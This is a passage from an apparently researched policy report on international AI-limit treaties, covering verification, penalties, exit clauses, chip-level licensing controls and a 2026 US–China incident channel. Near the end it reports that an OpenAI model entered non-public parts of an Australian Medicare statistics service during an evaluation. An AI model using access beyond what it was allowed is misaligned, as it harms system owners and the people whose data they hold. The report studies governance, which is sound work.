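| Attend a crisis meeting or publish safety rules | Yes |
| Report a break-in to another organisation's computers | Often, because the victim may notice |
| Report an incident inside a laboratory | Only through insiders or intelligence |
| Keep to a declared number of chips at known sites | Yes, if the country admits inspectors |
| Build no secret data centres | Partly: large sites are visible, but scattered chips are harder to find |
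| Keep every training run below a compute threshold | Not reliably |
| Keep models below a capability threshold | Not reliably |
| Stop specified AI research | Hardly at all |

The last three duties are hard to check for different reasons. For a compute threshold, monitors lack trusted equipment to confirm what chips have run. For a capability threshold, they would also have to confirm that the model they tested is the one in use, and Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing is immature. Research may leave the least physical evidence. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research but acknowledges that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable.

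A drafter who needs a limit soon should therefore begin by limiting the number of chips at inspected sites and the capacity each country may add. The cap on individual training runs could take effect once both countries have tested the monitoring equipment together. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that the 1996 nuclear test ban later adopted, and AI negotiators will not have that long. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version of the security processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. A cap on training runs that binds the parties before then would probably depend mainly on their intelligence services, and an assessor should rate it as much less durable than the limit on chips.

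## Making violations costly

Detecting a breach deters governments only if the violator then loses something. In the calculations so far, the violator lost only the other side's restraint, because both sides returned to racing. Drafters can add other consequences, and research on alliances and other treaties suggests which ones governments take seriously.

### Costs paid in advance and costs paid on breach

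*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for a government to make a promise believable. It can sink costs by spending money before anyone tests the promise, for example on bases in an ally's territory or staff for a joint headquarters. Or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer if it breaks its word, for example by promising so publicly that voters would punish a retreat. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. On average they do better by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely.

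Sunk costs work as a test of sincerity. Morrow (1994), in *Alliances, Credibility, and Peacetime Costs*, models an alliance as helping its members fight together but imposing costs on them in peacetime. A government that cares little about its partner will not bear those costs. Morrow accepts that the test is imperfect, since many allies fail to honour their promises in war.

The test could fail completely for an AI limit. Suppose the agreement is worth 20 to a sincere government and 8 to one that expects to leave soon. An entry cost of 10, such as fitting sensors in every large data centre, keeps out the government that expects to leave. But the agreement may be worth 25 to a government that plans to train in secret while its rival holds back. Any entry cost high enough to deter that government would also deter the sincere one. The Soviet Union was in the same position as the secret violator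 when it joined the Biological Weapons Convention.

Money already spent also does little to prevent a later breach, because a government can't recover it by complying. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two kinds of cost that help with this. Instalment costs continue over time, like an annual payment to an inspectorate. Reducible costs are incurred at the start but shrink if the government follows through, like a deposit refunded for compliance. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds made promises more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low. A refundable deposit is therefore worth trying in an AI agreement, though the experimental results may not hold in negotiations between nuclear powers.

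### How large a penalty has to be

The compliance condition can include a penalty. Let P be the harm a government suffers once others discover its breach, on top of the return to racing, and let p be the chance of discovery in each period. Complying is at least as good when:

G ≤ pδ × [(C − D)/(1 − δ) + P]

Suppose that δ is 0.9, that mutual restraint is worth 1 more per period than racing, and that a breach brings a gain of 10 per period until others discover it.

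| Chance of discovery in each period | Smallest penalty that deters the breach |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 12.2 |
| 25% | 34.4 |
| 10% | 101.1 |

Penalties can make up for slightly weak monitoring, but not for very weak monitoring. With a 25% chance of discovery, the penalty in this example would have to be 34.4, more than three times the whole future value of mutual restraint, which is 10. Few governments would sign on those terms, because of the risk of false alarms. If false alarms triggered the penalty in 2% of periods, a compliant state would lose about 0.7 a period on average, most of what it gained from the agreement.

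### What a bad reputation costs

States that break alliances face consequences later. *The Costs of Reneging* (Gibler, 2008) found that a state's record of keeping or breaking commitments affected both its later alliances and its later disputes. *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* (Crescenzi et al., 2012) used data from 1816 to 2000 and found that states with a reputation for keeping agreements were significantly more likely to join future alliances.

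Unreliable states still find allies. Narang and LeVeck, in *International reputation and alliance portfolios* (2019), counted 71 violations of two-party alliances between 1919 and 1989 and looked at which kinds of alliance the violators joined afterwards. For each past violation, a state that gained a new ally was about 4% more likely to do so in an alliance of three or more members, where others could make up for its absence. Partners also appeared to hedge. A state held about 5% more two-party alliances for each additional violation by its least reliable ally. Narang and LeVeck warn that the causation in this second result could partly run the other way, because a state with many allies is more likely to have an unreliable one.

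These effects are small. Including past violations added only about one percentage point to how well the model explained which kind of alliance a state joined. Reputation may also fade in ways that matter for AI agreements. Gibler attached it to individual leaders, so a new American president would not inherit a predecessor's reputation, while Narang and LeVeck attached it to the state. LeVeck and Narang (2017), in *How International Reputation Matters*, argue that violations are informative only if they separate reliable allies from unreliable ones, so other governments learn less from a breach when nearly every state is breaking promises.

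Narang and LeVeck note a further advantage for major powers, which end up in more alliances despite past violations because other states want their protection. The Soviet Union broke its pacts with Poland in 1939 and Japan in 1945. In 1967 it still held twelve two-party alliances, more than any other state in the data, though several of those allies had little choice.

Other governments may even welcome a broken promise. Henry (2020), in *What Allies Want*, argues that allies look for signs that a partner's interests match their own, rather than judging its character, and that a partner too loyal to someone else may drag them into a war. Henry tests this on the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55. American leaders feared that allies across Asia would lose faith in them if they failed to defend Kinmen and Matsu, but only South Korea and the Philippines wanted a firmer stand. Australia, Britain,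 Canada, Japan and New Zealand wanted the United States to press Taiwan's government to give the islands up. These five allies were relieved when the United States eventually withdrew its promise to announce a guarantee for Kinmen.

Henry's evidence comes from a single crisis, and the reactions of South Korea and the Philippines also fit a rival theory by Jonathan Mercer, in which allies blame disloyalty but give no credit for loyalty. Still, the evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that every broken promise alarms every ally.

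Reputation will restrain the United States and China only weakly. If the United States secretly exceeded a training limit, allies that feared Chinese AI might be pleased, and China's partners might be pleased if China did the same. Countries that want frontier models or chips have few other suppliers, so they can't easily punish either power by going elsewhere. Reputation matters more between the two rivals themselves. Mattes found that states with a record of violation got later alliances with more precise terms and more military institutions. A state caught cheating could likewise expect its rival to demand far more intrusive inspections in any later agreement.

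### What a review of treaties found about enforcement

The broadest evidence on penalties comes from a 2022 review by Hoffman and colleagues. Hoffman explained for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records, and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties numerically. The review analysed 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, Nautilus' interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier.

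*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Global Strategy Lab's summary of its review, reports that only trade and finance treaties made measurable progress towards their goals. Treaties on security, human rights, humanitarian matters, the environment and the sea did not. Of the four design features the researchers compared, only enforcement, which included financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies, had the potential to improve results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

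The review's result for oversight is weaker evidence against inspectors than it appears. Many oversight bodies, such as the UN's human rights committees, can do little more than read reports and publish criticism, whereas inspectors of an AI limit would give a rival the evidence it needs to retaliate. The review is better read as a warning against setting up inspections without deciding how to respond to what they find.

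The case for enforcement has weaknesses too. Poirier told Nautilus that trade treaties worked with or without it, so enforcement is not essential. States may also accept penalties mainly where they already expect to comply. The review measured whether treaties achieved their aims, which is a harder test than whether governments kept their promises, and Global Strategy Lab says that the quality and breadth of the underlying studies must improve. Poirier and Hoffman explain in a summary for policymakers that the review covered only treaties among more than two countries. It therefore provides no direct evidence about a deal between the United States and China. However, treaties with few members did better, which favours a narrow agreement.

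Hoffman adds that treaties seem to work mainly by changing what governments consider normal. Ratification had much smaller effects, and entry into force had none. This finding is encouraging for AI summits and declarations, but norms that develop slowly are little help against a secret training run that takes a few weeks.

### Withdrawing restraint, trade and computing

Reciprocal suspension is the simplest penalty. If one party commits a serious breach of a two-party treaty, international law already allows the other to suspend the treaty in whole or in part. The objection is that suspending a limit restarts the race both sides wanted to avoid, so a government might ignore small breaches, and its rival would know this.

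A proportional response is more believable. If one country installed 50,000 chips above its limit, the other could install 50,000 of its own until the first removed the surplus. But the treaty should not let either party suspend inspections. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, and the United States responded by withholding data and notifications. Both said they would keep to the numerical limits, but each lost much of its ability to check whether the other did.

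Trade penalties can hurt a violator without adding to the AI race. Members could treat the violator like a non-member and stop selling it chips and chip-making equipment. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, mentions that smaller powers could also make access to their markets depend on AI agents meeting agreed standards. The main objection is that such threats lose force as their targets become self-sufficient, and the United States has already used much of its leverage on China.

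The United States and China have leverage over each other because each depends on the other's exports, and that leverage would take years to disappear. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers of electronics and weapons need, and the United States soon negotiated. That autumn each government agreed to suspend some of its controls for a year. An AI agreement could use the same dependence by making each country's access to the other's supplies, including rented computing, conditional on its own compliance.

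Each country could also place some of its data centres in a third country, which would shut them down after a proven breach. In effect, these would be the deposit that Quek's results favour. But the host may act for its own reasons. In September 2023 the United States allowed $6 billion of Iranian money to move from South Korea to banks in Qatar as part of a prisoner exchange. A month later, after Hamas attacked Israel, American officials said that Qatar had agreed not to release the money. Iran had not broken the exchange agreement. China would expect similar treatment from any host that depended on the United States for its defence.

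Dividing the data centres among several hosts, some closer to each side, would reduce this danger. So would a rule that no host may act until an independent panel has found a breach. Neither country would put its most sensitive work abroad, but data centres that served ordinary customers would still be expensive to lose. This idea has been studied much less than chip controls, so drafters should treat it as a supplement.

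### Controls inside chips and AI agents

Some proposals would make a breach technically difficult instead of punishing it afterwards. The security hardware that Aarne and Petrie describe could stop a chip from running a forbidden job, or from running at all without a current operating licence. They suggest that rival blocs could each build the sealed casing around the chips the other uses, since each would have a strong incentive to make that casing hard to open.

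A rival could use this control for other purposes. In a crisis over Taiwan, for example, a government that could refuse licences might shut down its opponent's computing. Aarne and Petrie advise against letting one bloc build the processor that handles the other's licences, because a hidden flaw could let the builder restrict those chips in unexpected ways. Their paired processors would avoid this risk, but might raise the added cost of security from 5% to 10% of a chip's cost. Aarne and Petrie also discuss requiring several approvers to agree to any new rules, with a baseline set of rules that would apply if they cannot.

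These precautions address the fear of a secret switch better than the fear of a deadlock, because either bloc could refuse a licence that required approval from both. The baseline rules would therefore have to keep ordinary computing running during a dispute and block only very large training runs. Even then, neither government is likely to accept such hardware in military systems, so the controls would suit declared training sites best.

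*Treaty-Following AI* applies a similar idea to software. Governments would deploy AI agents that carry out instructions but refuse any action that would violate a designated treaty. If a treaty forbade attacks on power grids, an agent would refuse an order to prepare one. The article presents this as a way for governments to make self-enforcing commitments, if it proves technically and legally feasible.

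A government that wanted to cheat could use a different agent. Other states would need to know which agents it was running, which brings back the monitoring problem that the proposal was supposed to ease. The article also covers only agents that states deploy, not those of private companies, which train most frontier models. And an agent that reads a vague treaty in its own government's favour would prevent very little cheating.

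The best reply is that cheating would become easier to notice as agents take over more of the work of governments. An official who wanted to break a treaty would need a separate set of unrestricted agents, computers to run them, and people willing to keep the secret. The article suggests that agents could apply the ordinary legal rules of treaty interpretation, or that a special body could settle disputed meanings. Restricting agents would probably work best for bans on specific acts, such as cyberattacks on named kinds of target. It is a weak safeguard for a cap on training, because the people who decide to start a forbidden run can do so without asking an agent.

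### The threat to disable a rival's project

The harshest proposal would replace legal penalties with sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". They expect that if a state tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals will respond by disabling the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Rivals would start with spying and covert tampering, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to missiles.

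Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists and needs no long negotiation. They doubt that a country could escape it by building underground, which would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. To keep the threat stable, though, they would have governments agree to tell each other which acts would provoke which responses, put large data centres far from cities, allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services, and not fortify their sites. They model that last promise on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences.

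The main danger of sabotage is escalation. If each act had a 5% chance of starting a war, ten of them would bring a 40% chance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that AI projects might become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage. Only the threat of missile attack would then remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that stability requires each side to see the other's projects well enough and be able to sabotage them. If only one side could, the other would have good reason to hide its work or strike early.

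Supporters can reply that an unrestrained race is dangerous too. *Against racing to AGI* acknowledges that mutual deterrence slows both countries down, whereas a race speeds both up. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect that cyberattacks would usually be enough without missile attacks.

Covert sabotage is a poor way to enforce a treaty, even if it never leads to war. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide an attack. But a government that blames its own engineers for a sabotaged run will not learn that its breach had consequences. A government may also mistake an accidental failure for sabotage and retaliate.

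Open attacks can also destroy the verification an agreement depends on. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA the following month, and inspectors could no longer confirm where its highly enriched uranium was.

Treaties can also hold without the threat of force. Nobody threatened to sink the battleships that Japan, Britain or the United States might have built in the 1920s. The prospect that the others would build more was enough to restrain each country for fourteen years. Governments will probably consider sabotage if they see a rival approaching a decisive lead, whatever the treaty's terms. A treaty can reduce this danger by requiring consultation before any attack on a data centre, but it should not list sabotage as a penalty.

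### Deciding on a penalty in advance

A treaty can match each kind of breach with a response and state how the violator can end it.

| Breach | Response | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Late or empty incident report | Outside investigation at the government's expense | It delivers a full report |
| Refusal to admit inspectors | Loss of rented computing | Inspectors complete their visit |
| Too many chips at a declared site | The other party may add the same number | The violator removes the surplus |
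| Secret data centre | Loss of the deposit and of chip supplies, and the other party may suspend its limit | Both parties agree on new terms |

Someone still has to rule that a breach has occurred. If the accused government can veto the ruling, the penalties are useless, as they were for biological weapons because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. The World Trade Organization solved this problem in 1995 by reversing the usual rule, so that a panel's ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, votes to reject it.

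The United States got around the WTO's rule by blocking the appointment of new appeal judges. Since December 2019 the appeals body has had too few members to hear a case, so a government that loses can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved indefinitely. An AI agreement with a similar panel should let the secretariat fill any seat that a party leaves empty for more than 30 days.

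## Setting the duration, renewal and exit terms

Most penalties for breaking a limit apply only to members, so a government that wants to exceed the limit might leave the agreement first. Drafters therefore have to decide how long the agreement lasts, how the parties renew it, and how a party can leave.

Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* describes the dilemma that exit clauses create. An exit clause insures a government against a treaty that turns out badly, so the government is more willing to join and may also accept stricter duties. Once the treaty is in force, however, the same clause lets a government leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, which gives its partners less reason to spend money on complying. If drafters make leaving too hard, some governments will refuse to join, and others will break the treaty when complying is more burdensome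 than they expected.

An easy exit gives a government that would rather obey the law a legal way to leave the agreement, but it does not stop a government that can cheat in secret, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed.

### Exit clauses and how often states use them

Most treaties let states leave. Helfer reports that *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) found exit clauses in 60% of a random sample of 142 treaties, most of them between two states. Nearly all the human rights agreements had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not. Using a later sample, *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) found withdrawal clauses in 70% of agreements and escape clauses, which let a state temporarily suspend some of its duties, in 19%. Only about 6% had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date.

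Notice periods are usually six or twelve months. Koremenos and Nau found longer notice periods in treaties whose members could gain by cheating while others complied, as they could under an agreement limiting AI. When the danger was that governments would later change their minds, treaties were more likely to have a long initial period when nobody could leave. These findings describe what negotiators choose but don't establish whether those choices work.

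A long notice period does not necessarily deter states from signing. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020) studied 619 environmental treaties in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods. In theory, a long notice period protects each signatory against sudden withdrawal by the others. However, few of the treaties had such long periods, and governments may feel differently about a technology with military uses. States also preferred exit clauses like those they had accepted before, which is a reason to use standard wording.

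Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. They came from only 191 of the 5,416 treaties in the data, an average of about eight withdrawals for each of the 191. Some governments left to gain bargaining power. The United States, for example, quit the International Labour Organization in 1977 and returned in 1980 after the organisation changed its behaviour.

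A state that lawfully leaves a treaty can still damage its relations with the remaining members. Using data on all treaties registered with the United Nations, Schmidt found that those members ratified fewer later agreements with the state that left. That might matter to the United States or China if the remaining members supplied its chips or materials.

### How long alliances have lasted

McCallion (2024), in *Grand strategy*, cites estimates that alliances among other states lasted less than ten years on average between 1815 and 1944, while American alliances since the Second World War have lasted more than forty. If the risk of ending were the same every year, an alliance would have a 35% chance of lasting a decade if the average life were ten years, and a 78% chance if it were forty.

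Generous exit clauses did not shorten the American alliances. NATO's members have been free to leave on a year's notice since 1969, and so have both parties to the US-Japan treaty since 1970. McCallion, who favours fewer American commitments, argues that the United States came to treat its alliances as ends in themselves after the Soviet threat ended. Its allies also still wanted American protection.

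A limit agreed between the United States and China would have neither advantage, so the older figure of less than ten years is the safer guide. Even that figure measures how long alliances existed, which can be longer than the time they constrained anyone.

### When a treaty has no exit clause

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which states adopted in 1969, supplies rules for matters that a treaty's drafters left out.

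| Article | Rule |
|---|---|
| 54 | A state may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent |
| 56 | If the treaty has no exit clause, a state may leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and must give at least twelve months' notice |
| 62 | A state may leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms their remaining duties |

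It is hard to predict how Article 56 would apply to an AI limit. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) recounts that in 1963 Humphrey Waldock, one of the lawyers preparing the Convention, proposed that when a treaty had no exit clause, states could leave if it was an alliance but not if it was a disarmament treaty. His colleagues disagreed, and the compromise lists no kinds of treaty, so whether a state may leave depends on the parties' intentions and the treaty's nature. An AI limit is closer to disarmament than to an alliance, so a government might have no lawful way to leave. The United States has also never ratified the Convention, and whether Article 56 binds states that have not ratified it is unsettled.

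Article 62 would seldom help. Finke suggests it might apply if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. But anyone negotiating a limit today would foresee that danger, so a government could hardly claim later to be surprised by it.

Drafters can make more use of other rules in the Convention, which require a departing state to obey the treaty until its notice period ends and keep it responsible afterwards for any earlier breach. A government therefore can't lawfully escape a penalty by announcing its exit after others catch it in a breach.

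### Five treaties that states left or allowed to expire

| Treaty and who left | Notice | Stated reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT): North Korea | Three months required; North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended it, and announced in January 2003 that it would leave the next day | American hostility and an IAEA resolution | Six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, despite UN sanctions |
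| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty: United States | Six months, from December 2001 | The treaty prevented defences against terrorists and "rogue states" | Russia renounced START II, an arms treaty that had never taken effect |
| INF Treaty: United States | Six months, from February 2019 | Russia had deployed a banned missile | The United States soon tested a missile of its own that the treaty had banned |
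| New START: neither party withdrew | None, because the treaty expired in February 2026 | None required | No treaty limited the two largest nuclear arsenals |
| Landmine ban: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland | Six months, from the summer of 2025 | The military threat from Russia, which never joined | The five became free to make and lay mines; the ban still binds most of the world's states |

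The NPT does not specify whether time already served on a suspended withdrawal notice still counts, and North Korea exploited this gap. It suspended its 1993 notice one day before it would have taken effect, then claimed ten years later that it needed to give only one more day. Finke notes that many members still don't recognise the withdrawal. States may generally revoke a notice before it takes effect, as Helfer (2019) points out in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*. An AI agreement should specify that a government which suspends or revokes its notice must serve the full notice period if it later decides to withdraw.

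North Korea had also expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002, before announcing its departure. It then restarted the reactor they had been monitoring and used the plutonium in weapons.

The American exits followed the rules more closely. Both treaties required a state to declare that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, but they let the state judge this for itself, and the requirement did not prevent either withdrawal. The ABM exit caused no immediate crisis, and the two countries signed a new treaty on nuclear warheads during the notice period. But in 2018, President Putin presented several new weapons as Russia's response to the American missile defences that followed the exit.

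The United States tested its missile sixteen days after the INF Treaty ended. It had clearly done much of the preparation while the treaty was in force, which was allowed because the treaty did not ban research. A government could likewise use the notice period of an AI agreement to install chips and prepare a training run to start once it was no longer bound. Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the INF Treaty either (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

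New START shows how a fixed term can end an agreement without anyone having to take responsibility. The treaty had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years, which the parties agreed to in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and never resumed it. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump at first called this a good idea but later said he wanted a new and better treaty. New START expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Russia then promised to stay within the limits as long as the United States did, but without inspections.

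States left the landmine ban because of a threat from outside the treaty. Russia had never accepted the ban, so its neighbours were giving up a weapon that their most likely attacker could use. The Baltic states and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal in March 2025, and Finland soon followed. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas) found that an organisation can often survive one member's exit, but that several departures make it more likely to die. The landmine ban has about 160 members left and will probably survive, but an agreement to limit AI with five members could not survive losing many of them.

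Ukraine wanted to be free of the landmine ban too, but a state at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war ends. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead, although the treaty has no procedure for suspension and other members objected. Helfer warns of this outcome when exit is too hard, so drafters who forbid withdrawal in an emergency may find that states violate the treaty instead.

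### Five years or no end date

Finke proposes that a limit on AI computation last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose relaxation conditions, which must be met before the limit could rise. These would have to address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse, and severe disruption to society. If the parties had not agreed on the conditions after five years, they could extend the limit for two more years or let it end. A government could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

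The model for this is the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, whose members promised to study the problem before they agreed on cuts. Finke would instead apply limits from the start while experts worked out when to loosen them. None of the earlier treaties Finke surveyed contains conditions for ending it once its purpose is achieved.

Good conditions are hard to write. If the limit could rise after a period with few AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep it could cause an accident. A government might also reject the judgement of an expert council. Technical tests can give false confidence. In Finke's account of work on a system's resistance to misuse, testers spent 3,000 hours on the system, and none defeated it in all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the test to the public, several people did so within five days. A rule that raised the limit after the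 first result would have raised it too soon.

Scher and colleagues take the opposite approach. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Article XV of their draft agreement gives it unlimited duration and requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal. During those months, the departing state must show that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. It must hand over its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, other states may still act against it, with force as a last resort, if they have credible evidence that it is trying to develop superintelligence.

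These terms make sense if superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, because a right to leave would then let one state endanger the rest. They are much less convincing as a way to make a state comply. A government leaving to build more powerful AI would be very unlikely to surrender its chips first. If it expected others to insist, it would have a reason to stay and cheat secretly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their terms go beyond precedent and that sanctions did not stop North Korea.

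The exit cases favour an agreement with no end date, although they are few. The NPT began with a 25-year term and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, so a fixed term can lead to a lasting agreement. But New START's parties were barely cooperating when they needed to replace it. Finke also recognises that companies expecting a limit to end would spend its last months preparing to expand, and that opponents could organise around the expiry date. A known end date could also cause the early collapse that the model of power shifts predicts.

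Drafters can still use the relaxation conditions from Finke's design at scheduled revisions of the limit. If the parties failed to agree at a revision, the old limit would remain. This would put less pressure on them than it seems, because a fixed compute threshold becomes less restrictive every year as software improves.

### Four months or twelve

Finke chose four months to protect members against an outsider. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and started building a data centre for them, members would want to be free of the limit before the data centre opened. Construction could take four months, the fastest pace so far, or twelve months for a gigawatt-scale site.

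Members also need protection from one another. A longer notice period gives the remaining members more time to negotiate, strengthen their defences or prepare to expand. The table compares each notice period with each building time, counting months from the day a member gives notice. For the outsider, it assumes that a member gives notice on the day construction starts.

| Notice period | Building time | When the member is free to respond to an outsider | First use of a departing member's new site if it may build during notice | First use if it may not |
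|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | The day the outsider's site opens | Month 4 | Month 8 |
| 4 months | 12 months | 8 months before it opens | Month 12 | Month 16 |
| 12 months | 4 months | 8 months after it opens | Month 12 | Month 16 |
| 12 months | 12 months | The day it opens | Month 12 | Month 24 |

A four-month notice period protects members against an outsider better than a twelve-month one, but it leaves no margin if the outsider can build a site in four months. If members took two months to notice the site, they would remain bound for two months after it opened. Their response would come later still if they first had to build new data centres. With a twelve-month period, even members who gave notice when construction began would be bound for eight months after the site opened, long enough for the outsider to complete several large training runs.

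Twelve months' notice clearly protects the other parties better against a departing member than four months' does. With four months' notice, a member that builds quickly might begin forbidden work at a new site only four months after announcing its exit. Banning new construction during the notice period adds the whole building time to the other parties' warning. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, for example, Japan could not start a battleship until its two years' notice had ended, and it commissioned the *Yamato* only in December 1941, seven years after giving notice.

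Building times offer no protection against the use of chips that are already in place. A departing state could start a forbidden run on them the day its notice period ended and, at the largest sites, finish it within days. The other parties should be released from the treaty on that same day. In a two-party treaty they would be, because one party's withdrawal ends the treaty for both. In a larger agreement the others would normally remain bound, so the text should let every member leave on the date a withdrawal takes effect if the United States or China is the one withdrawing.

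### A separate clause for outsiders

No single notice period works well against both dangers. Drafters can require twelve months' notice for withdrawal and add an escape clause, like the one in the London Naval Treaty, for growth outside the agreement.

Governments tend to overuse escape clauses they can invoke on their own judgement. World trade rules used to let a government suspend a concession when imports seriously injured its producers, provided it offered compensation or accepted retaliation. Helfer reports that governments used this clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994, and that compensation and retaliation became trivial. Trade rules later relied more on requiring governments to prove that their circumstances justified the suspension. When the United States imposed emergency tariffs on steel in 2002, other countries challenged them at the World Trade Organization and won, and the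 United States removed the tariffs the following year.

An AI agreement could require similar proof. A member would show an independent panel evidence, such as satellite images, that an outsider was building a site above an agreed size. The panel would rule within 30 days. If the panel agreed, every member's limit would rise to match the outsider's site, and would return to its old level if the outsider joined or closed the site. If members noticed the construction at once, they would be free to respond about three months before even a fast-built site opened.

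A member could abuse this clause by helping a friendly country build the site that triggers it. The panel should reject a claim from any member whose companies supplied the chips or the money for the site. That rule would not catch every hidden arrangement, so a limit on total chip sales to outsiders would still be useful.

### The terms with the best support

| Term | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
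| No end date, with scheduled revisions | New START's expiry and the finding that alliances with a stated term were no less prone to violation | Moderate |
| Twelve months' notice | Common practice, environmental signatures and the building-time test | Moderate |
| No new capacity during notice | The Washington treaty and the American missile test after the INF Treaty | Moderate |
| A suspended notice starts again from zero | North Korea's exit from the NPT | One case, but the rule costs little |
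| An escape clause for outsiders | The London treaty, trade rules and the landmine departures | Weak to moderate |
| Inspections for a year after exit | Investment treaties | Weak |

Investment treaties often protect existing investments for ten to twenty years after a state withdraws from the treaty. Investors can enforce that protection through arbitration, but AI inspectors would need the departing government's permission to enter. A deposit returned only after a final inspection could give that government a reason to admit them, though a government that thought it was about to win the AI race would probably give up the deposit.

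The evidence for this combination is better than for either complete design, but it does not show how much longer an AI limit would last. The five exit cases are all failures or departures, so they omit treaties that survived because their exit terms reassured nervous members. Peacock and colleagues studied signatures, not compliance. The building-time test depends on figures that could soon be out of date. If construction became much faster, a ban on building during the notice period would add less warning, and the panel would have to rule on outsiders within days.

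## Assessing one existing arrangement and two proposed treaties

The table lists eight questions, based on the evidence so far, to ask about any AI safety agreement. The right-hand column gives the answers that should lower an estimate of the agreement's durability.

| Question | Worrying answer |
|---|---|
| What must each party do, and which event triggers the duty? | The text leaves the event or the action undefined |
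| How far does the duty depart from what each party would do anyway? | It asks a lot of a government that thinks it is winning |
| How soon would the others learn of a breach? | Only after the breach has paid off |
| How could power shift, and can the terms adjust? | The terms assume today's balance |
| Who at home could end the agreement? | One leader, with an opposition that never accepted it |
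| Which states have to take part? | One of them is missing, or any defector ruins the agreement for everyone |
| What does a violator lose, and who rules on the breach? | The accused government can block the ruling |
| How does a party leave? | Quickly, while the others stay bound |

Identifying the feature most likely to fail first, and the amendment that would best protect it, is more useful than adding up the answers. A total would be misleading because a single weakness can be enough to end an agreement.

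### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, each government published its own account of what they had agreed on AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House text, which announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The Chinese text, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), has "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

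The difference in terms is probably harmless today, because American officials use "super intelligence" for AI in general. But a government that wanted to keep quiet about an accident with a modest model could later argue that the model was not super intelligent. Neither text is a treaty, and the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

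The bigger problem is how much both texts leave out. In mid-November, EconoTimes (2026) noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* that neither government had publicly specified who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report, or what either side should do after an alert. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that the content of the notices is unclear.

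In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The incident involved an American model and an Australian victim, and the harm appears to have been slight. Had the channel existed then, American officials could not have determined from either text whether to alert China.

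The vague wording also makes it hard to judge whether the governments have kept their promise to meet. Their teams had already discussed AI during trade consultations just before the state visit, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China "in November 2026". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported on 11 November that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models.

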